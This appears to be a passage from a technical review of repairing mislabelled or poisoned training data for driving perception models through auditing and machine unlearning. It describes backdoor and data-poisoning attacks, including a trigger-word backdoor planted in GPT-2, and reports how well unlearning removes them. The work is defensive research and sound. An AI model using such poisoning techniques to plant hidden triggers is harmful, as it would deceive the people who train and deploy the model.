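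REC√D shows how much the share of errors found depends on the underlying detector. Its main comparison included 330 errors. Even when the researchers accepted very uncertain predictions, one detector's proposals missed 144 of them (44%) and another's missed 70 (21%). Once the researchers included small pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. The detectors rarely predicted small pedestrians because they had seen few in training. A developer who audits a dataset with a detector trained on the same dataset will therefore tend to miss the same people that the annotators missed. A detector trained on other data, or one that uses lidar, might not miss them.

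These results suggest that a developer using the confidence ranking could identify roughly 60% of the errors in KITTI (α ≈ 0.6) and 40% in Cityscapes (α ≈ 0.4). Larger objects are easier for a detector to find, so the identified errors would not be a random sample of all errors, which is what Goel and colleagues assume in their experiments.

### Why deletion suits missing boxes badly

Unlearning methods usually remove whole training examples, and in object detection an example is normally an image. Cityscapes has about 18 original labels per image, so deleting an image because one pedestrian was left unlabeled would also discard those labels, most of which are correct.

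The 5,249 boxes missing from Cityscapes average about 1.5 per image. If they were spread at random, about 78% of the images would lack at least one box, and deleting all of those images would leave less than a quarter of the dataset. Missing boxes probably cluster in crowded scenes, so fewer images would be deleted, but they would be the ones with the most people in them, which are the most useful for training a pedestrian detector.

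A developer could instead remove the influence of just the faulty region by setting the training code to ignore it. This would only stop training from pushing the detector to overlook the woman behind the van, whereas adding the missing box would also teach the detector to find her. If the detector gives her a probability of 0.1, adding the box raises the penalty from about 0.1 to 2.3, and training pushes the probability up.

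Deleting images doesn't save much annotation work either, because a developer has to search them first. On KITTI, three annotators together needed about 73 seconds to search one image for all seven classes. Drawing a box and collecting 11 answers took roughly another 33 seconds per object. For an image with one missing box, deletion therefore saves only about 33 of 106 seconds. At 73 seconds per image, searching a million images would take about 20,000 hours, which explains the interest in automatic methods.

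Some errors are better candidates for removal. REC√D found 85 pedestrian boxes in KITTI that contained no pedestrian. A developer can delete such a box and keep the rest of the image.

Corrected labels help a model only after it is trained on them, and the REC√D study did not retrain a detector. In preliminary experiments, Penquitt and colleagues trained detectors on the annotators' probabilities instead of single labels, which brought the detectors' confidence slightly closer to human judgement. Yang and colleagues' experiments with randomly deleted boxes suggest that restoring boxes should improve detection, but the results can't be used to estimate how much it would improve for half-hidden pedestrians.

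### Tracing a failure back to the training data

A developer can also start from a failure and look for the training examples that caused it. Influence functions can help, but their scores are often unreliable for deep networks. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make them more useful for finding poisoned data, starting from as little as one affected test image.

Suppose an attacker has added a faint pattern to some training images and changed their labels, and the model now misclassifies a test image that contains the pattern. The method first scores each training image by estimating how much it contributed to this mistake. It then alters the test image, for example by blurring or rotating it, pairs it with a random label and computes the scores again. This breaks the link between the pattern and the wrong class, so the scores of poisoned images fall sharply, while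 those of clean images usually change less and in no consistent direction. One alteration isn't enough to separate the two groups, so the method uses several and flags the training images whose scores drop under nearly all of them. The developer then removes the flagged images and retrains the model, or uses an unlearning method.

Li and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and Imagenette contains larger photographs in 10 classes. The attacks were a visible patch with changed labels, a faint pattern across the whole image with changed labels, and Witches' Brew, which alters images almost invisibly and leaves their labels correct. An attack counted as removed if it succeeded on fewer than 5% of the affected test images after retraining. Δ-Influence removed all three attacks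 on all three datasets. The next-best methods succeeded in three of the six CIFAR cases.

Only 2% to 37% of the images the method flagged on the CIFAR datasets were actually poisoned. With the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, it found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 3,800 of the 50,000 training images. Overall accuracy hardly fell, since CIFAR-10 has thousands of examples of each class. A driving dataset may have far fewer photographs of wheelchair users to spare, and the method might mistakenly flag correctly labelled photographs that resemble the failure.

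The wrong flags also affected which unlearning methods worked. Retraining, or continuing to train on the remaining images, kept accuracy high. Two faster methods, SCRUB and SSD, removed the attacks but reduced accuracy.

For a carmaker, the flagged images may be more useful as a list for people to check. In the CIFAR-10 example, a reviewer would check seven or eight flagged images to find each poisoned one, compared with 100 images picked at random. More examples of the failure can shorten the list. On Imagenette with the visible patch, the share of flags that were correct rose from 49% with one affected test image to 67% with five, and stayed at 67% with ten.

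Finding the right examples can matter more than finding most of them. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing those and the clean images it wrongly flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 81% instead left the attack working every time. To stop the faint-pattern attack, however, the developer had to remove nearly all of the poisoned images. A developer therefore can't tell from the share of bad data found whether removing it will be enough.

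The method failed against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image, though the same approach worked on CIFAR-100. For a driving company, this is a reason to start from a recorded failure on the road or in a simulator.

Missing annotations are probably harder for Δ-Influence to trace than poisoned images. The method can score a poisoned image as a single training example, but a missing box leaves an object treated as background in an image whose other labels may be correct. To trace a missed pedestrian, the method would have to score the many regions within each photograph instead of whole images. Most background regions are correctly labelled and also train the detector to report nothing, so the few that contain unlabelled people might not stand out as images with an attacker's pattern do.

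## Experiments in which all the bad data is known

A developer with a complete list of the bad examples can retrain without them, so approximate unlearning is only worth using if it repairs the model about as well with much less computation. Researchers usually test this by adding errors to a clean dataset, so that they know exactly which examples are bad. The best methods work almost as well as retraining when the errors are wrong labels, but they often leave the fault in place for several kinds of deliberate poisoning.

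Some related methods don't need a list of the bad examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, correct a model with a small set of similarly corrupted examples when the training data is no longer available. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, use the model's own behaviour to estimate which examples are bad.

### Five ways to update the model

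Santana and Cordeiro, in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five unlearning methods on wrongly labelled images. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the trained model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The training penalty is then only about 0.1.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set. It changes the parameters to raise the penalty for the label "dog" and doesn't use the retain set. Lowering the probability of "dog" to 0.001 raises the penalty to 6.9. The penalty has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and can damage the rest of the model. To prevent this, Santana and Cordeiro used a step size 130 times smaller than for the other methods.

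**Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the retain set alone. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from examples they no longer see, rather than training directly against the wrong labels.

**Random relabelling** gives each bad example a label drawn at random from all the classes, then trains the model on those examples and the retain set. With ten classes, the cat photograph has a one in ten chance of getting the right label. Training on random labels teaches the model nothing useful about cats, but it reduces the model's confidence in "dog", because the penalty across many relabelled photographs is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes.

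**SalUn**, short for saliency unlearning, uses the gradient to find the parameters that most affect the penalty on the forget set. Santana and Cordeiro say it raises that penalty by changing only those parameters, and keeps the penalty on the retain set low using the other parameters. They also call SalUn a relabelling method, which doesn't fit this description.

**MUNBa** treats unlearning as a bargain between forgetting and retaining. At each step it calculates the change that would best serve each aim, then picks a compromise that can't be made better for one aim without making it worse for the other. This prevents forgetting from overwhelming retention, as it can in gradient ascent.

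### Results with wrong labels

Santana and Cordeiro trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which they had changed some labels. They trained each model for 200 passes through the data and ran each unlearning method for ten passes. They ran each of these experiments three times.

One experiment added 40% label noise to CIFAR-10 by swapping labels between similar-looking classes. The uncorrected model reached 89.4% accuracy and retraining reached 93.3%. Fine-tuning reached 92.8%, closing almost nine tenths of the gap, and random relabelling, SalUn and MUNBa reached between 92.2% and 92.6%. Gradient ascent barely helped, at 89.5%. MUNBa had a clear advantage only with extreme noise. With 80% random label noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 79.7%, while none of the others got above 77%.

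Because human errors are rarely random, Santana and Cordeiro also made the chance of a wrong label depend on the image. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise of this kind, random relabelling came within about three percentage points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

Santana and Cordeiro also tested the methods on real labelling errors in Food-101N, which has 310,009 training photographs of 101 kinds of food. An estimated 20% of its labels are wrong, and they used the list of wrong labels supplied with the dataset.

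| Model | Accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 71.30% | 703 (original training) |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19% | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84% | 36 |
| Random relabelling | 73.10% | 41 |
| SalUn | 72.86% | 45 |
| MUNBa | 72.75% | 91 |
| Retraining | 74.19% | 422 |

Random relabelling took about a tenth as long as retraining and finished 1.09 points below it. Retraining gained only 2.89 points, so random relabelling achieved 62% of retraining's improvement. Fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa achieved between 50% and 54%. Santana and Cordeiro ran each method only once on this dataset, so the small differences between those methods may be due to chance. They write that all five methods substantially outperformed the uncorrected model, but in their table gradient ascent did slightly worse than that model.

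In this experiment, unlearning saved a little over six hours on one graphics card. A carmaker would probably give up that saving for the extra accuracy. The saving would be larger for a driving model, but Santana and Cordeiro tested no network larger than ResNet-18, and they acknowledge that the savings they claim for large models are an extrapolation.

The team also tested fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa with lists of between 25% and 100% of the randomly wrong labels. Accuracy rose steadily as the lists became more complete, and even partial lists produced substantial gains. This makes sense for random errors, since each one does a little damage on its own. The team did not test lists that also include correctly labelled images, although automatic audits of street photographs wrongly flag many of them.

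### The cost of deleting useful examples

Removing bad examples can also make a model worse. Santana and Cordeiro replaced some CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images that belonged to none of the ten classes, and labelled the new images at random, so a photograph of a chair might be labelled "frog". They compared the uncorrected model with one retrained without the out-of-class images. In a mixed case, they also shuffled the labels of some ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

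| Bad data in the training set | Uncorrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 30% out-of-class images | 95.11% | 93.77% |
| 60% out-of-class images | 95.11% | 90.98% |
| 30% out-of-class images and 30% shuffled labels | 89.34% | 75.64% |

Santana and Cordeiro's explanation is that the out-of-class images were still real photographs. The network learns the wrong class from a picture of a chair labelled "frog", but the picture also helps it learn to recognize edges, textures and shapes. The wrong label does little harm because the test contains no chairs. Deleting the picture removes that benefit along with the wrong label.

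Unlearning methods that imitate retraining can cause the same loss of accuracy. With 30% out-of-class images, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 95.11% to 93.31%, and random relabelling, the best method on Food-101N, lowered it to 90.46%. Gradient ascent did best, at 95.03%, because it changed the model least. In the mixed case, random relabelling and SalUn reached about 89%, far above retraining but no better than the original model.

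The size of the effect is uncertain, because some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The uncorrected model scored exactly 95.11% whether 30% or 60% of its images were replaced, although replacing 60% should have left it with 20,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images instead of 35,000. The retrained model scored 90.98% in one case and 75.64% in another, although by the paper's description both cases leave about 20,000 correctly labelled images. Santana and Cordeiro don't explain these results. The general point doesn't depend on these results, since it is well established that models usually get worse with less training data.

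A driving dataset has similar cases. Suppose annotators had no label for mobility scooters and marked them as cars. Deleting those photographs would stop the detector from learning that scooters are cars, but it would also remove most of its training examples of scooters. The detector might then miss scooters altogether, which could be more dangerous than classifying them as cars.

In *COLUR*, Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that correcting labels works better than forgetting them. They trained image classifiers on clean data, then continued training on new data in which half the labels were wrong. They gave four unlearning methods the true list of wrong labels. They compared these with nine methods for learning from noisy labels, which had no list but could work out better labels for the images.

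On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels cut accuracy from 84.9% to 65.1%. SalUn, the best unlearning method, raised it to 79.4%, while the best noisy-label method reached 82.1%. An unlearning method based on influence functions reached only 65.3%, almost no improvement, which fits the theoretical doubts about using those estimates on deep networks. The gap between the best unlearning and noisy-label methods was much larger on a set of cat and dog photographs covering 37 breeds. The wrong labels cut accuracy from 89.3% to 53.7%, and the best unlearning method raised it to 67.4%, compared with 89.2% for the best noisy-label method.

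Sui and colleagues argue that unlearning can weaken a wrong belief but adds no correct information to replace it. Their method, COLUR, does both. It compares two copies of the model, unlearns labels on which the copies confidently disagree, and then trains on the images again with improved labels. On the pet photographs, COLUR reached 91.2% accuracy, but the relearning steps alone reached 90.1%, so unlearning contributed little. On a set of flower photographs, adding unlearning to the relearning steps raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%.

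The study has no comparison with a model retrained on only the correctly labelled images, so its results don't show the weakness of the unlearning methods separately from the effect of losing half the new data. That loss probably mattered a lot for the pet photographs, since the whole training set had only 3,680 images. But a carmaker with a complete list of wrong labels is in an even better position than COLUR, because annotators can supply the right labels.

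### Poisoned data

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about unlearning. They gave eight methods the full list of poisoned examples and allowed each up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The methods included gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, noisy fine-tuning (which adds random noise at each step) and SCRUB (which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set). The team tested them on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, poisoning between 1.5% and 2.5% of the images, and on GPT-2, an early language model, with film reviews.

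The attacks had different aims. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning makes it misclassify one chosen image without changing its other answers. In the language model, the team used a backdoor that changed the output whenever a review contained a particular word. They also designed a harmless attack to detect whether any influence of the deleted data remains.

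Some methods did well against indiscriminate poisoning. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten passes through the data.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, uncorrected | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers only | 49.9% | 43.3% |
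| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, fine-tuning recovered 87% of the lost accuracy and SCRUB recovered 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this kind of poisoning, which seems too harsh given their own figures. Changing only the last layers left the model worse than doing nothing would have, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance. The team did not limit how much the attack could alter an image, and concedes that such an attack may not be realistic.

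Targeted poisoning was harder to remove. The team used Witches' Brew, the nearly invisible attack from the Δ-Influence experiments. No method removed the targeted fault while keeping accuracy close to that of a retrained model. Fine-tuning generally preserved overall accuracy but left the fault in place. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered overall accuracy by much more than ten percentage points. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the attack worked on only about 30% of the chosen images, and the rest had no fault to remove.

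In the tracer experiment, the team added faint random patterns to 750 training images. The patterns don't noticeably affect accuracy, but the trained model becomes very slightly more sensitive to them than to new random patterns. The team set a sensitivity threshold that only 1% of new patterns would pass. Before unlearning, 2.8% of the patterns from the training images passed it, and perfect unlearning would reduce this to 1%.

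Fine-tuning left it at 2.8%, even though the model's accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above the 89.9% from retraining. Noisy fine-tuning lowered it to 1.5%, with 87.3% accuracy. Gradient ascent lowered it to 1.8%, but accuracy fell to 62.1%. A remaining tracer has no effect on how a car drives, so these figures are weaker evidence about safety than the results of the targeted attacks.

Methods that helped with one task sometimes failed on another. Gradient ascent weakened some poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Noisy fine-tuning kept most of the image classifier's accuracy but lowered the language model's by several points. A carmaker therefore couldn't assume a method that works on an image classifier would also work on a planner.

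### Why the fault can survive

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned examples may move the model's parameters much further than ordinary examples do, so a small amount of computation isn't enough to move them back. To test this, they trained a simple linear classifier on features from ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images changed its parameters far more than removing 384 ordinary ones.

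The other explanation concerns direction. Fine-tuning on clean data may push the parameters in directions that have almost nothing to do with the change the poison made. For example, suppose a simple detector calculates its score for "pedestrian" as:

score = a × (leg-like shapes) + b × (white patch)

The patch value is 1 if the photograph contains a white patch and 0 if it doesn't. Poisoned training has set its weight, b, to −5, so a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector. The patch value is 0 in every clean photograph, so changing b doesn't affect the score or the penalty. The gradient for b is therefore zero, and fine-tuning on a million clean photographs would leave b at −5. Training on correctly labeled photographs that contain the patch would change it.

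Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear model trained on artificial data, where the fine-tuning steps were almost at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. They conclude that an effective method must use the poisoned examples.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team tested it with indiscriminate poisoning, the kind that fine-tuning mostly repaired in the full network. A deep network also shares parameters between many patterns, so training on clean images can weaken a backdoor by accident. Gradient ascent and SCRUB didn't remove the targeted faults without serious side effects, even though both methods use the poisoned examples.

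### A larger comparison

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including two exact ones, on the same type of network and dataset. Their results fall between those of the other two studies. In one experiment, they added a small visible patch to 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them all as a single class. Given the full list of poisoned images, all but five methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high.

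The five exceptions failed in different ways. After one method, the model kept its accuracy on ordinary images but still assigned 35% of images with the patch to the attacker's class. A retrained model did so for about 10%, the share of test images that belong to that class. After L-CODEC, the model assigned every image to the attacker's class, so its accuracy was 10%.

In another experiment, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei swapped labels between pairs of classes. With 2,500 wrong labels, four methods restored accuracy on test images but still gave the wrong labels for the poisoned training images. With 5,000 wrong labels, one of those four became the best method overall. A developer who chose a method based on the smaller test might have rejected the one that worked best in the larger test.

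Some methods lowered accuracy substantially even when there was no bad data to remove. When the team tested the removal of 1,000 random, correctly labelled images, retraining lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.9%, while L-CODEC lowered it to 69.6% and took about eight times as long. The team used the settings from each method's original paper, and better tuning might have prevented some of these losses. But a carmaker would have to do that tuning for its own model, which would reduce any time saved by not retraining.

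### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of corruption. If some cats are labelled "dog", the retain set still contains many cats labelled "cat", and fine-tuning on those images counteracts the error. A targeted attack affects an unusual case that the retain set may contain no information about, so ordinary training is unlikely to correct the error.

Missing pedestrian labels could behave either way. If annotators overlooked half-hidden pedestrians in some photographs but labelled them in others, the remaining labels would contradict the error, and fine-tuning might repair much of the damage. If they skipped nearly all of them, the retain set would contain hardly any labelled examples to fine-tune on. None of these studies tested this directly; they all used models that give one answer for a whole image or text.

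The amount and visibility of the poison may also matter. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei's patch was easy to see and appeared in 10% of the training images, while Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted attack was nearly invisible and used 1.5%. Similarly, they note that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, had removed simpler backdoors in earlier work but failed on their attacks.

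Different training settings could explain some of the remaining difference. Santana and Cordeiro fine-tuned with a step size of 0.013, while Pawelczyk and colleagues generally used 0.001. Larger steps move the model further from its faulty state in the same number of passes, so they might have removed more of the poison. Neither study tested the other's settings.

The studies also measured success differently. Santana and Cordeiro measured running time and average accuracy on a clean test set. Average accuracy is a sensible measure for random label errors, because the damage is spread over all the images, but it barely reflects a fault that affects only a few. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a successful targeted attack changes one answer and lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. By comparison, in Santana and Cordeiro's experiment with similar-looking classes, accuracy typically varied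 by 0.25 to 0.37 points between repeated runs of the same method, for all methods except gradient ascent.

A dangerous error in a pedestrian detector could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are half hidden behind parked vans. After a good repair, the detector finds 180 of those 200, but after an unsuccessful one it finds only 80. If the two versions do equally well on everyone else, their overall detection rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The unsuccessful repair would look almost as good on average, even though the detector still misses 60% of the half-hidden pedestrians.

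## Experiments in which only part of the bad data is known

A developer will rarely find every bad example in a driving dataset. Even the best automatic check in the street-photograph audits failed to detect many of the missing boxes. Retraining after removing only some of the bad examples can leave a fault intact, but some newer methods remove a backdoor when the developer has found only a tenth of the poisoned images. The evidence for repairing wrong labels is weaker, and nearly all of it comes from experiments in which the known errors are a random sample of all the errors.

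### Why retraining is no longer the goal

Goel and colleagues score an updated model M on test images that were not in its training data. With x for an image and y for its correct label, their two measures are:

corrected accuracy = probability that M(x) = y, for x inside the affected domain

retained accuracy = probability that M(x) = y, for x outside the affected domain

Because researchers insert the bad data themselves, they can retrain a model without any of it and use that model as the ideal. They can then measure what fraction α of the bad data must be identified for a method's corrected accuracy to reach, say, 90% of the ideal model's accuracy.

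A carmaker can't train the ideal model because it doesn't know which of its remaining examples are bad. Retraining on the retain set would teach the model those errors again, so an unlearning method that exactly matched the results of retraining would leave the same errors in the model.

Goel and colleagues point out that this adds a statistical problem to the computational one, because the developer has to infer what is wrong with the undiscovered bad examples from the ones it has found. Results in learning theory suggest that this may be impossible when few bad examples are known, the error is subtle and each example contains many numbers. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 numbers, and Goel and colleagues' main backdoor test had only 500 poisoned images.

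### How retraining performed

Goel and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and a larger network, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100. In the backdoor test, they added the white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images and gave them all the same label. In the mislabelling test, they swapped the labels on half the images in two similar classes, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (5,000 wrong labels) and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100 (500 wrong labels). They gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the bad images, chosen at random.

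Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the list contained at least 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, the retain set still contained 100 poisoned images, which was 0.2% of the training data. In the mislabelling test, retraining worked steadily better as the list grew, much as Santana and Cordeiro's methods did with partial lists of random label errors.

As in the experiments with complete lists, the difference probably depends on whether anything in the retain set contradicts the error. Half of the 5,000 cats are initially labelled "dog". Deleting half of those wrong labels leaves 1,250 cats labelled "dog" and 2,500 labelled "cat", so the share of wrong labels falls from 50% to 33%. Deleting 80% of them reduces it to 17%. But the white patch appears only in poisoned images, so no matter how many of these the developer deletes, every remaining image with a patch still has the attacker's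 label.

The same arithmetic is a reason to label pedestrians that annotators missed rather than remove them from the training data. Suppose a dataset shows 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians, of whom annotators missed 900, and an audit finds 540 of those. Removing the 540 leaves 360 unlabelled pedestrians and 100 labelled ones, so 78% of the remaining examples train the detector to treat such people as background. Drawing the 540 missing boxes reduces that share to 36%, because 360 of the 1,000 pedestrians remain unlabelled.

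Fine-tuning and SCRUB, which both train on the retain set, also performed poorly on the backdoor. SCRUB did better than fine-tuning on that test but worse on the swapped labels. Bad Teacher, which trains the model to give random answers on the forget set, did poorly on both tests. Training on random answers may hide what a model learned from private data, but it doesn't teach the model the right answers.

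### Weakening the parameters behind a backdoor

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) doesn't retrain the model, so the poisoned images left in the retain set have less chance to reinstall the backdoor. It looks for parameters that matter much more to the identified bad examples than to the rest of the data, then moves them towards zero:

1. For each parameter, calculate how steeply the loss changes with that parameter on each forget-set example. Square these slopes and average them to get the parameter's importance to the forget set.
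2. Calculate its importance to the training data as a whole in the same way.
3. Divide the importance to the forget set by the importance to the training data. Call the result r.
4. If r is above a chosen threshold, multiply the parameter by λ/r, where λ is a number that sets the strength of the change. If λ/r is above 1, leave the parameter alone.

The simple detector from earlier has a weight b = −5 on the white patch in its score for "pedestrian". The slope for b is zero on clean photographs. If its squared slope averages 4 on poisoned photographs, which make up 1% of the data, its importance is 4 on the forget set and 0.04 on the whole training set, so r = 100. With λ = 1, the method changes b from −5 to −0.05, and the patch no longer hides pedestrians. The weight on leg-like shapes has similar importance in both sets, so it stays the same.

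SSD can work with a short list of poisoned photographs because a few are enough to identify b, and shrinking b removes the effect of the unlisted ones too. In Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests, SSD restored accuracy on images with the patch when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. SSD took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

The repair lowered retained accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. A carmaker could hardly accept the larger loss to remove a fault that appears only when a particular pattern is present. Results also depended heavily on the threshold and on λ. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of the two for each test and kept the one with the highest score. The score gave equal weight to accuracy on validation images and to the share of identified bad images whose predicted class changed.

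SSD failed completely on the mislabelling test. Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. With the backdoor, a few parameters had importance ratios as high as 800, but with swapped labels none reached 200. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

If the explanation is right, SSD is poorly suited to correcting a detector trained on images with missing pedestrian boxes. The detector probably uses many of the same parameters for half-hidden people as for people in full view, so there may be no small group of parameters to weaken. SSD would be better suited to removing a deliberate backdoor from a driving model.

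### Why SCRUB works when there are only two labels

Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a set of tissue scans labelled by whether they show cancer that has spread. As on the CIFAR datasets, retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher needed most of the poisoned images to be known, while SSD worked when few were known. SCRUB, which had struggled on the CIFAR datasets, also worked on PCam when few were known.

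SCRUB pushes the model away from its old answer on each identified image. With ten classes, moving away from "frog" gives the model no information about whether the image shows a cat or a lorry, but with two classes, moving away from the wrong answer is the same as moving towards the right one.

A pedestrian detector also makes a two-way choice when it decides whether each region contains an object. If the training penalty for a region with a missing box is −log(1 − c), where c is the predicted probability of an object, raising the penalty increases c and makes the detector more likely to detect the person. SCRUB might therefore work better on missing boxes than its CIFAR results suggest, although none of these studies tested this. Drawing the missing box would also increase c.

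### Potion: reducing the damage

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) aims to remove backdoors as well as SSD does while doing less harm to the rest of the model. The paper attributes much of SSD's damage to unreliable importance estimates. If a parameter's true importance is 0.01 on both the data to be forgotten and the whole training set, but the estimate for the whole training set is 0.0001, the ratio is 100 instead of 1, and SSD nearly erases a parameter the model needs. Potion estimates importance from changes in the size of the model's output instead of the loss, in a way that produces fewer extreme values.

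Potion also changes how the developer decides when to stop. Accuracy on the retain set is misleading because some of its labels are still poisoned. As the model recovers, its predictions stop matching those labels, and it appears to get worse. Potion instead tracks how many of the identified poisoned images the model gives the attacker's label. It starts by weakening very few parameters and gradually includes more, until that number falls to about a fifth of what it was. It doesn't aim for zero because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images really belong to the attacker's class, and forcing the model to misclassify them would damage it.

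Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup repeated Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images. Averaged over both CIFAR datasets and all identified fractions of the poisoned images, from 10% to 100%, their method, Potion, lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD. It also restored accuracy on images with the patch to 93.7% of the ideal model's level, compared with 83.4% for SSD. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

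They also tried Potion on a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, with larger photographs and other backdoors. The table gives corrected accuracy as a percentage of the ideal model's, again averaged over tests in which 10% to 100% of the bad data was identified.

| Dataset and backdoor | Uncorrected | Retraining | Potion | Ordinary accuracy lost with Potion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
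| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, white patch | 18.2% | 40.7% | 93.7% | 1.41 |
| Imagenette, white patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | 0.51 |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | 1.55 |
| Imagenette, faint waves over the whole image | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | 2.13 |
| ImageNet, white patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | 0.36 |

Potion did worst on ImageNet, the largest dataset, and on the wave pattern, which is mixed into the whole image. An attacker hiding a backdoor in street photographs would have reason to choose a pattern more like the waves than a white square. Potion still did far better than retraining in every case, and the gains appeared in more than one type of network.

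Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup did not test wrong labels. They argue that a model has to memorize each wrong label separately, so the known errors have nothing in common with the unknown ones. That is reasonable for random slips, but a labelling contractor who misreads a guideline makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Missing boxes around half-hidden pedestrians also share a pattern, though probably a less distinct one than a white patch.

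### REM: one method for several kinds of error

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a method's success depends on how much the bad examples resemble each other as well as on how many the developer has found. Randomly mislabeled images have little in common, images from swapped classes have more, and images with the same backdoor pattern have the most. A few leftover backdoor images can bring the whole fault back, because the model applies what it learned from them to every image that contains the pattern. A leftover random label mostly affects the model's answer for that one image.

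REM lets the model learn from the contaminated data again, but tries to direct what it learns from the bad examples into neurons that the developer later throws away. It works as follows:

1. Add new neurons to the trained network.
2. Train the original part of the network away from the labels of the identified bad examples. Stop when it gives those labels less than 20% of the time. This weakens the fault but also harms ordinary accuracy.
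3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the known bad examples. Each ordinary image uses the original network and its own random selection of the new neurons. The known bad images all use the same selection, so those neurons learn the fault strongly. Throughout this step, keep pushing the original part away from the bad labels.
4. Remove the new neurons and keep the original part.

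The undiscovered bad examples are still in the data during the third step. Ideally, they also reinforce the fault in the new neurons rather than in the original ones. In one backdoor test with half of the poisoned images known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label for 99% of the poisoned training images, and for about 10% after five passes.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images and a ResNet-9 with half the usual capacity. The results below are averages over random wrong labels, swapped classes and a backdoor, with 10% to 100% of the bad images identified.

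| Method | Bad training images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's average accuracy on clean images fell by 37 points, compared with one or two in its own backdoor tests. The drop came from using Potion on wrong labels, whose effects are not confined to a small group of parameters. A developer who misjudged the type of error could therefore make a detector much worse. REM avoided this drop and used the same settings throughout, which is useful when the cause of a fault is unclear.

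The main table shows REM under favourable conditions, because a smaller network memorizes fewer wrong labels, which makes the repair easier. With the full-size network, REM classified 65.4% of the bad images correctly, compared with 44.1% for retraining. On a Vision Transformer trained with photographs of house numbers, REM classified 84.7% of the bad images correctly, compared with 80.3% for simple gradient ascent and 65.3% for retraining.

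Accuracy on bad training images can be misleading for a self-driving car, because the car will never meet those exact images again. Schoepf and colleagues found that backdoor repairs on training images carried over closely to new images, but for random wrong labels the two results had little connection. Some of REM's average gain is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles new scenes. Ordinary test accuracy rose by only 0.6 points over the uncorrected model.

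REM takes up to ten passes through the data, a quarter of the number used in the original training. It saves less computation over retraining than Potion does, but it repairs the model better, which probably matters more for a safety fault.

### Working from a gradient or a simulated error

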